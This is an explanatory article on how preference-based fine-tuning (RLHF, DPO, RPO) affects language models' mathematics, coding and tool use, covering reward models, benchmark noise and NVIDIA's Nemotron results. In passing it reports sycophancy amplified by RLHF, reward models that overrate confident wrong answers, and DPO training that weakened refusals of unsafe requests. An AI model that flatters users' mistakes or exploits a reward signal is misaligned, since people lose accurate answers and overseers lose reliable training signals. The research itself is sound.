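# Side effects of preference-based fine-tuning on reasoning, coding and tool use

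## Preference training and how its side effects are measured

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage in training large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People, or other models used in their place, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. Most of the requests are general queries for everyday help, writing or information, but the training also changes how well models do mathematics, write programs and use software tools, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

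No one has established why this happens. Preference training may change how a model works through a problem, so that it finishes, repeats itself less and stays on task. If so, the training could also hurt performance on problems that need long or untidy work.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts a model's parameters to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with similar questions about other countries.

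Everything after that is post-training, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) divides into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers token by token. Preference training works on whole answers and teaches the model the contrast between better and worse ones. Training with verifiable rewards gives the model tasks whose results a program can check, against a known answer or a set of software tests, and rewards correct results.

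Developers combine these in different proportions and orders. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the classic pattern. It used roughly 10,000 example answers, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, and added verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was first trained at large scale on checkable problems, with preference rewards added only in a final, mixed stage. Because several stages affect a finished model's maths score, little can be learned from it about preference training. A useful test compares a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before the preference stage with one from just after.

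### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. As examples of style, the RLHF Book gives two possible answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests doing a single run-through and choosing the one or two points that matter most. A labeller who picks the warmer answer creates a preference pair that has nothing to do with arithmetic or code.

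The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns many such pairs into a score. It assigns each answer a number $r$ and assumes that the gap between two numbers fixes the chance that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs $r$. It is trained to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ across all the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

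This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a high score doesn't show that an answer is correct. A labeller's choice doesn't show this either, because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong. The data also reflects labellers' tastes for length and formatting. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that the reward model has to compress helpfulness, honesty and many other qualities into a single number.

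### How the score changes the model

In each round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer draws a batch of prompts, the model writes one or more answers to each, and the reward model scores every answer. An algorithm then updates the model to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. The next round starts from the updated model.

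Two algorithms dominate the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, pushes the model according to the surplus over that prediction, and limits the size of each step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the extra network and compares several answers to the same prompt with one another:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

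If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their values of $\hat{A}$ are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Every token in an answer receives the same value. Models in thinking mode write a long reasoning trace before they answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from NVIDIA, normally passes only the final summary to the reward model. The update still covers the whole output, so the summary's score can change reasoning that was not scored.

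Left alone, this process tends to drift towards text that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that copy. Wang and colleagues set the penalty to zero after finding that training was stable with a large enough reward model.

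Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO also uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the learned score with a measure of how much likelier the model has become to write each answer. This replacement is derived from a formula for the optimal policy of the RLHF objective. In its basic form, DPO trains on stored pairs of answers, while RLHF scores new answers that the model generates during training. If the model tends to ramble without reaching an answer, RLHF can penalise the rambling when it appears in those new answers, whereas DPO can penalise it only if the stored pairs contain rambling answers.

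### What a claim of transfer rests on

A preference stage may draw on the prompts the model practises on, the comparisons used to train the reward model, and rules that developers add to the reward. These can cover different subjects. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues removed mathematics and programming-contest prompts from the practice set, but the 82,000 pairs used to train their reward model included comparisons on science, engineering and code, so its scores reflected judgements of technical work.

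The scoring rules matter as much as the training data. If a response to an English prompt contained any non-English tokens, even in its reasoning, it received the lowest score in the batch minus 10. Outputs stopped at 12,000 tokens. If the reasoning trace had not ended by then, the reward model scored the whole unfinished text, typically low because it had never been trained on such text. Neither of these low scores reflects anyone's preference between two replies. A later gain in mathematics could therefore come from the general queries, the technical comparisons, or the low scores given to unfinished and mixed-language responses. Only the practice prompts were free of maths, and the first SFT stage alone had supplied 2.77 million worked maths solutions.

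A side effect here means any change in an ability that a training stage did not target. Side effects include transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another, and alignment tax, where training a model to behave as people prefer reduces its ability on other tasks. If the reward model was trained on code comparisons, a gain in programming ability is only partly a side effect.

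### Tests and scores

Six benchmarks recur in the evidence.

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AIME | Competition mathematics: 30 problems a year from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with answers a program can check |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming: recent problems (454 in version 6) with tests that the model's code must pass |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair: 500 real problem reports from code repositories, for which the model must write a working patch |
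| BFCL | Tool use: whether the model calls the right software function with the right arguments |
| IFEval | Literal obedience: 541 prompts with instructions a program can verify, such as a word limit |
| Arena-Hard | Likely human preference: 500 demanding user requests, on which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline |

Arena-Hard comes closest to measuring what preference training is meant to improve. IFEval scores can move in the opposite direction, because a very poor summary still passes if it stays under the word limit.

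The standard score is pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right in one attempt. Because models sample their answers at random, careful evaluators average it over repeated attempts and write avg@8 or avg@64. Pass@k is the share of questions on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If one model solves each of ten questions half the time, and another always solves the same five and never the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At pass@4, the first model scores about 94% and the second still scores 50%. A rise in pass@1 with no rise in pass@k therefore suggests that a model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, saw this pattern in DeepScaleR, a model trained with verifiable rewards, which beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9 points at pass@1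 but by only 0.2 points at pass@10.

Every test also has a token limit. An output that reaches the limit is cut off and normally counts as a failure, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Wang and colleagues allow 64,000 tokens on AIME and LiveCodeBench and 32,000 on SWE-bench Verified. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the limit and confirmed that tighter limits lower scores. They also found that longer answers are more often wrong even when complete. Hard problems lead to both longer answers and more wrong ones, so this finding is weaker support for brevity than it looks.

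### Why two points on AIME are weak evidence

One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so a 2-point gain can appear only in an average over many runs. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise that affect such gains. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, while data noise comes from which questions were chosen out of many equally good ones. Repeated sampling reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

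*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an average score $\bar{s}$ on $n$ questions marked right or wrong as $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. For a model that scores 80% in one run of 30 questions, the standard error is 7.3 points and the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 94%.

Comparing two models question by question measures the difference between them much more precisely. If both models tend to fail the same questions, the effect of question difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted. The table applies Miller's formulas to 30 questions, with the chance of a correct answer spread evenly from 0 to 1. For the paired rows, it assumes a correlation of 0.95 between the two models' chances of answering each question correctly, a high value chosen to suit two checkpoints of the same model.

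| Comparison of two models on 30 questions | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference clear of noise at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, 1 answer per question | 12.9 points | 25 points |
| Unpaired, 64 answers per question | 7.6 points | 15 points |
| Paired, 1 answer per question | 10.7 points | 21 points |
| Paired, 64 answers per question | 2.1 points | 4 points |

Even the best of these designs cannot distinguish a single 2-point gain from chance. This is true even for scores far from 50%, which are somewhat less noisy. On HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points without pairing or averaging and at 2 to 4 points with both.

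The measured variation in scores agrees with the arithmetic. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) repeated an eight-sample evaluation of one model on AIME 2024 sixteen times and reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 for pass@8. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), changing only the random seed moved avg@8 on the same exam by 4.6 points for one model and 3.8 for another. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can disagree. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs and found that changing the computing hardware could shift AIME scores by up to 8 points, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between scores from different laboratories. Published error bars may not help much, because standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, according to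 a finding by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Scores on larger benchmarks are more reliable. At a score of 60%, one run of LiveCodeBench's 454 problems has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a 10-point gain there is unlikely to be due to chance. Small gains are also more credible when they recur across separate tests and several models.

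### Four explanations for a real gain

If a preference stage on general queries raises a maths or coding score by more than noise, the model might be making better use of what it already knows. The RLHF Book describes post-training this way, as extracting ability latent in the base model. In that case, the model would choose suitable methods more often. Its pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large $k$ hardly changes, and the gain should remain when the token limit is generous.

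Alternatively, preference training may act as a regulariser on trajectories, making them more orderly (finished, less repetitive, in one language) without adding knowledge. A trajectory consists of a model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer. If this account is right, accuracy should improve on questions the model used to get wrong because it looped, drifted or gave no final answer, and barely change on questions where its work was already orderly. Testing this account against a better choice of methods requires examining the outputs, because either would make success more reliable and so comparing pass@1 with pass@k cannot separate them.

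A simpler explanation may be that preference training raises the score only by acting as a length penalty. Shorter outputs hit the token limit less often, so the score rises even if the reasoning is no better. Evaluators can test this by raising the limit until truncation is rare and checking whether the gain disappears. Developers can test it by training with a length penalty and no preference data, then checking whether the same gain appears.

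Finally, the model may have changed only its style. Its Arena-Hard score would then rise, because judge models respond to tone and layout, and would fall back under style control, a statistical correction for such features. Style affects tests with checkable answers less, but it can still change their scores. A grading program that expects the answer in one format will mark a correct answer in another format as wrong, so training that only changes how the model formats its final answer can raise its maths score without improving its maths. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend graders that recognise equivalent expressions for this reason.

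## What the training objective predicts

If RLHF maximised its objective perfectly, the trained model could still produce every output the starting model could, but probability would shift from low-reward outputs to high-reward ones. From this, one can calculate when a preference reward raises or lowers accuracy on a mathematics problem.

### The optimum is a reweighted starting model

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the outputs that the model writes. To find the distribution that maximises the objective for a single prompt $x$, define

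$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

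The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the result from this property alone and traces the formula to control theory in 2007, well before language-model researchers rediscovered it.

If one output scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 with $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 with $\beta=0.1$.

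Real training only approximates this optimum. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* that the formula holds only with the KL penalty, which many recent recipes leave out. In a recipe without the penalty, such as *Nemotron-Cascade*, the learning rate and the number of training steps limit how far the model moves.

### Accuracy follows the covariance of reward and correctness

Let $\lambda=1/\beta$ be the pressure towards high reward, and let $c$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other. Accuracy $A$ is the average of $c$ over the reweighted distribution. Differentiating it with respect to $\lambda$ gives

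$$\frac{dA}{d\lambda}=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c\,r]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(c,r)=A(1-A)\,(\bar r_{\text{correct}}-\bar r_{\text{other}})$$

Accuracy therefore rises whenever correct outputs score higher on average than the model's other outputs. This can happen even if the reward doesn't measure correctness, as long as it favours something that correct outputs have more often.

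The factor $A(1-A)$ makes the effect largest on problems that the model solves about half the time. If correct outputs score 1 higher than incorrect ones, accuracy initially rises by 25 percentage points per unit of $\lambda$ on a problem with 50% accuracy, but by only about 2 on one with 98%. Accuracy stays at zero on problems the model never solves.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version of this for any behaviour and uses it to explain why preference training can make models agree with users' mistakes. It also shows that the direction can reverse as pressure grows, because the exponential heavily weights rare outputs with extreme scores. Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct and score 1, 49% are wrong and score 0, and 1% are wrong but so impressive that they score 5. Accuracy rises from 50% to 57% at $\lambda=0.5$, then falls to 41%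 at $\lambda=1$ and below 2% at $\lambda=2$. Preference training could therefore improve a model's mathematics at first, then make it much worse if training continues with the same reward.

### Which reward reaches a mathematics problem?

The formula treats every prompt separately. Under the formula alone, training on general queries would leave answers to mathematics problems unchanged. Any side effect arises because the same parameters produce all the answers, so adjusting them for one kind of prompt also changes the answers to others.

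Rearranging the formula gives a way to describe what carries over. For any trained model,

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is, up to a constant for each prompt, the reward that would have produced the model's new behaviour. This is the implicit reward on which DPO rests. Anyone with the checkpoints from before and after a preference stage could compute it on mathematics outputs and see whether it favours finishing, brevity, confidence or correctness.

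The training objective alone does not determine how preference-based fine-tuning will affect reasoning, coding and tool use. Training on letters and travel advice might teach a model to finish its tasks in every domain, or only to be friendly. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude from earlier work that DPO's implicit reward generalises to prompts unlike the training data less well than a separate reward model does.

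Applying a reward model directly to mathematics isn't necessarily better than leaving mathematics prompts out of RLHF. Wang and colleagues excluded them because they considered the reward model's scores for mathematics less reliable than those of a program that checks answers. In early experiments, including the prompts lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, which is small enough to be noise. If the drop was real, habits learned from general queries improved mathematics more than training on the reward model's scores for mathematical answers did.

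### A worked example

Suppose that, on one problem, 50% of a model's outputs are finished and correct, 25% are finished and wrong, and 25% are unfinished. Training on general queries has given it an implicit reward of 1 for finishing, with $\beta=1$. The formula multiplies the weight of each finished output by $e$, so the share of correct outputs becomes

$$\frac{0.5e}{0.5e+0.25e+0.25}\approx 0.59$$

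The table compares this with two other rewards, one given only to correct outputs and the other only to outputs that are finished but wrong. A judge who mistakes confidence for accuracy might give the second kind.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Correct | Finished but wrong | Unfinished | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 50% | 25% | 25% | 67% |
| Finishing | 59% | 30% | 11% | 67% |
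| Being correct | 73% | 13% | 13% | 84% |
| Being finished and wrong | 35% | 48% | 17% | 42% |

Rewarding completion raises accuracy by 9 points without improving the finished answers, but it can't raise accuracy above 67%, however strong the pressure. The fooled judge's reward lowers accuracy by 15 points, a larger change than the 9-point gain, although both rewards start with a covariance of the same size (0.125). The gain from rewarding completion slows as fewer unfinished outputs are left to complete.

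This calculation assumes that the extra finished outputs are correct as often as the old ones. A real model might learn to stop early and guess, which would make the gain smaller.

The same reward for short outputs can also help on problems where the model rambles but hurt on problems that need a long solution. Suppose that on a harder problem, 20% of outputs are long and correct, 50% are short and wrong, and 30% never finish. A reward of 1 for short outputs cuts accuracy from 20% to 11%.

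### Two meanings of "regulariser"

In machine learning, a regulariser is usually a term that keeps a model from fitting its training signal too closely. The KL penalty does this by holding the model near its starting point. When preference training acts as a regulariser on trajectories, however, the effect comes from the reward itself rather than the KL penalty.

These two pressures oppose each other. If the preference reward improves mathematics by tidying trajectories, a stronger KL penalty should reduce the improvement.

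The KL penalty limits how far the model moves in any direction. In the worked example, the helpful finishing reward moves the model by only 0.06 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and the fooled judge moves it by only 0.12. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) adds that the penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, where the reward model greatly overrates a few rare outputs.

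How much the reward changes the model also depends on how much the reward varies between outputs. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL distance grows with $\lambda$ at the rate $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$. If every output to a prompt earns the same reward, the reward doesn't change the model's outputs to that prompt. A reward for finishing should therefore have no effect on problems where the model already finishes every time.

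### What the four explanations predict

The four candidate explanations for a gain in mathematics or programming lead to different predictions about the outputs.

| Explanation | Truncation | Output length | Accuracy among finished outputs | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of existing knowledge | Little change | No fixed direction | Rises | Rises at small $k$, hardly at large $k$ |
| More orderly trajectories | Falls, mainly where outputs looped or drifted | Falls on those outputs, little change elsewhere | Steady on each problem, or higher if disorder also caused wrong answers | Rises at small $k$, hardly at large $k$ |
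| Length penalty | Falls | Falls everywhere, including on orderly outputs | Steady, or lower on problems that need long work | Rises under a tight token limit, flat or lower under a generous one |
| Change of style | No change | Reasoning unchanged, final answer may change | No change with a grader that accepts any format | No change with such a grader |

Truncation rates alone cannot distinguish orderly trajectories from a length penalty. Only a length penalty should shorten outputs that were already concise and complete. Truncation rates are therefore most useful alongside the lengths of outputs that finished both before and after training.

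Accuracy among finished outputs is easy to misread, because training can change which problems produce finished outputs. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the model always finishes them and gets 80% right. It finishes 20% of its attempts at the hard half and gets 30% of those right. If training raises the finishing rate on hard problems to 80% and changes nothing else, overall accuracy rises from 43% to 52%. But accuracy among finished outputs falls from 72% to 58%, because more of them come from hard problems. Comparing this accuracy before and after training on each problem separately avoids the distortion.

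Pass@k can mislead in a similar way. Reweighting cannot make a model write anything it had no chance of writing before, so it should not add solved problems at very large $k$, but it might at the values of $k$ used in practice. If a model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@100 on that problem is about 10%. Making the solution 2.7 times as likely raises this to 24% without adding any new knowledge.

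### How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

DPO has the same optimum but can miss it, which matters for mathematics. Its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely. Suppose the chosen answer drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%. The loss falls because the chosen answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair.

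Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and other words, including "Yes", became more likely.

The update shows why similar answers cause trouble. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes each step as

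$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is how much the log-probability gap between the two answers has grown since training began. If the model represents the two answers in nearly the same way, the upward and downward pushes mostly cancel. What remains is the difference between the representations, which may point towards something unrelated to either answer or even opposite in meaning.

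Pairs of mathematics solutions often share long identical stretches. For example, two solutions might both begin "4 boxes of 12 pens hold", continue with 48 in the chosen solution and 46 in the rejected one, and then use the same words again. Before the numbers, the text is identical, so the upward push on the chosen solution and the downward push on the rejected one cancel exactly. After them, the contexts differ by only one number, so lowering the probability of the rejected solution's words also lowers the probability of the same words in the chosen solution. The downward push can be the stronger one when the rejected text is less probable under the model, because updates act more strongly on improbable tokens.

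In 2024, Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive, a modified loss with an extra term that keeps the chosen answer's likelihood high. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they had observed that DPO could lose accuracy when few edits separated the two answers.

Razin and colleagues found that edit distance was a poor guide on UltraFeedback, a collection of general preference pairs. Their own measure, the CHES score, did much better. With $H_c$ and $H_r$ as the sums of the model's internal representations across the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

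$$\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\|H_c\|^2$$

Among training groups of 512 preference pairs, those with higher scores always caused more displacement. This doesn't rule out displacement for near-identical mathematics solutions, since text that matches almost word for word is likely to have similar representations too.

High-scoring pairs also often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. This complicates the idea that preference training makes trajectories more orderly, because pairing a concise chosen answer with a rambling rejected one is the obvious way to teach a model to stop rambling.

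Displacement may be harmless in conversation, where the lost probability can go to another good reply. In mathematics, more of it is likely to go to errors because only a few responses are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. Displacement can also weaken safety training. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both answers were usually refusals, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

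Preference-based fine-tuning can make the chosen answers more likely, as it did in the experiments on UltraFeedback when the pairs had low CHES scores. Some researchers consider a fall in their likelihood inevitable, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). Their argument works if the chosen answers are typical of what the starting model writes, which they need not be. If they are, the average change in log-probability is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which cannot be positive.

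A common remedy is to add an imitation loss on the chosen answer. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), plain DPO made chosen solutions to grade-school problems less likely, while the added loss made them more likely and improved test accuracy. But *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports worse results with the added loss when the model generated new preference pairs in each round.

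Reinforcement learning has a related weakness. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) documents correct answers whose probability rose little or fell under GRPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) gives an example from a model that uses a search tool. Two nearly identical trajectories ended in different answers, the correct "North Queensland Cowboys" and the incorrect "North Queensland". Because GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit, the penalty for the wrong answer also applied to the sound search steps before it.

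### Why training on a model's own outputs may forget less

Preference training could also harm a model's mathematical ability by overwriting what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One argument is that reinforcement learning is less prone to forgetting than SFT because the model learns from its own outputs.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly by method A 40% of the time, correctly by method B 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Rewarding correct answers removes the wrong ones and keeps the ratio of A to B, giving 80% A and 20% B. This is the closest fully correct distribution to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. Imitating a teacher who always uses method B also produces perfect accuracy, but moves the model 2.3 nats from the original.

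In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest fully successful distribution that the model can represent. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, reinforcement learning preserved its other abilities better than SFT did at similar scores on the new task. A curve predicting forgetting from the KL distance on the new task explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

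The image experiment also separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose SFT labels that kept the model as close as possible to its starting point, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a comparison on science questions, SimPO, a relative of DPO, was trained on answers the model had not generated itself and caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Preference training on stored pairs may therefore lack RLHF's protection against forgetting.

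Stored answers may do little to prevent forgetting, even if the model wrote them itself. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), models trained only on samples from their initial version forgot severely, while refreshing the samples at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting.

Later work disputes how much the source of the data matters. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source and the learning rate separately while training small models to copy larger ones, and found that the learning rate determined how much they forgot. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that SFT causes far less forgetting than earlier studies suggested if developers choose its settings to preserve existing abilities. The distance a model moves from its starting point may not fully explain forgetting either. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*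 (2026), two models moved almost equally far by another measure of distance, but one retained 95% of its earlier ability and the other 83%.

The argument needs another step to cover RLHF, because preference scores have no upper limit. Once a model always passes under a pass-or-fail reward, further changes can't increase its reward. But a preference score can keep rising, so without a KL penalty, training can keep moving the model away from its starting point.

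Even on-policy training offers little protection when rewards conflict on similar prompts. Wang and colleagues give the example of rewarding detailed, step-by-step reasoning first and concise answers later. If the prompts are similar, the new reward is likely to carry over to the old task, where it favours the wrong outputs. Staying close to the starting model is not enough in such cases. In the worked example, the fooled judge lowered accuracy by 15 points while moving the model only 0.12 nats.

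Wang and colleagues attribute a drop in IFEval scores after RLHF to such a conflict. Their general queries resembled IFEval's prompts, but the reward model gave higher scores to qualities that can conflict with following instructions literally. The conflict may depend on the reward model. In the successor recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), RLHF used a generative reward model, which writes out its judgements, and had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores.

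## Developers' before-and-after reports of gains

Some developers test the same model just before and after a preference stage. In 2025, NVIDIA published two such reports in which mathematics and programming improved after training on general queries. Reports from 2026 are more mixed, and the gain seems to depend on the model's earlier training.

### Llama-Nemotron

NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes reasoning models with 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters. For the 49B model, NVIDIA took Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, and made it smaller and faster. NVIDIA then used SFT to train it to imitate the reasoning of stronger models such as DeepSeek R1. Of the 33 million SFT examples NVIDIA collected, 67% were mathematics, 31% code and only 0.1% chat.

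For the preference stage, NVIDIA used reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a method related to DPO. The model generates answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. RPO trains the gap in implicit reward between the better and the worse answer to match the difference in their scores, whereas DPO only widens that gap. The prompts came from HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-annotated comparisons, and NVIDIA trained the model for two rounds of 500 steps each.

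Its Arena-Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1. NVIDIA reports that, except for IFEval, scores also improved on every other benchmark it used, which covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, contest programming and function calling. Neither the prompts nor the reward model had been optimised for these subjects, so the researchers speculate that RLHF "helps the model better utilize its existing knowledge and skills".

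This conjecture fits both a better choice of methods and more orderly trajectories, and *Llama-Nemotron* has no experiment that separates the two.

It also gives no figures for each benchmark immediately before and after the preference stage. Its table for the 49B model compares the SFT checkpoint with the finished model, which had also trained on instruction-following with verifiable rewards and been through model merging (combining the parameters of several checkpoints). Between the two, AIME 2025 scores rose from 50.0 to 60.0 and LiveCodeBench scores from 40.9 to 45.5. But IFEval scores also rose, from 81.9 to 89.2, even though the preference stage had lowered them, so the table can't show how much that stage contributed. With thinking mode off, the finished model scored slightly lower than the SFT checkpoint on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems (74.0 versus 76.8).

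The results for the 8B model are easier to interpret because it received only SFT and then two rounds of RPO. AIME 2024 fell from 62.5 to 61.3, the first half of AIME 2025 fell from 51.6 to 47.1, and MATH500 rose from 94.4 to 95.4. Each AIME drop amounts to less than one question, so there is no sign of a real change in mathematics. Preference optimisation can therefore leave mathematical performance unchanged. This isn't a failed replication of the 49B result, because the 8B model's training targeted instruction-following and control over thinking mode instead of general helpfulness.

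### Nemotron-Cascade

Wang and colleagues provide the figures that *Llama-Nemotron* lacks. They ran about 800 steps of RLHF directly after SFT, before any stage that rewarded correct mathematics or working code, and tested three models after each stage. Two of the models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, always use thinking mode. The third, a "unified" 8B model, can answer with or without it.

The table shows each model's scores before and after RLHF, including on four benchmarks not described earlier. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten options per question. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. IFBench resembles IFEval but uses less familiar kinds of instruction.

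| Benchmark | 8B thinking | 8B unified | 14B thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 → 89.9 (+18.2) | 70.0 → 90.1 (+20.1) | 76.9 → 93.1 (+16.2) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 → 67.3 (+10.6) | 56.7 → 67.2 (+10.5) | 63.1 → 72.3 (+9.2) |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 → 86.4 (+2.6) | 83.6 → 86.1 (+2.5) | 86.9 → 88.4 (+1.5) |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 → 75.1 (+3.5) | 72.8 → 75.0 (+2.2) | 81.1 → 81.8 (+0.7) |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 → 67.3 (+3.1) | 63.5 → 66.8 (+3.3) | 68.3 → 71.3 (+3.0) |
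| MMLU-Pro | 74.5 → 76.2 (+1.7) | 74.4 → 77.8 (+3.4) | 76.0 → 77.7 (+1.7) |
| MMLU | 83.6 → 83.9 (+0.3) | 83.0 → 83.1 (+0.1) | 84.9 → 85.2 (+0.3) |
| IFBench | 23.2 → 23.9 (+0.7) | 21.2 → 24.5 (+3.3) | 24.3 → 25.6 (+1.3) |
| IFEval | 66.3 → 45.5 (−20.8) | 70.8 → 50.1 (−20.7) | 69.8 → 56.2 (−13.6) |

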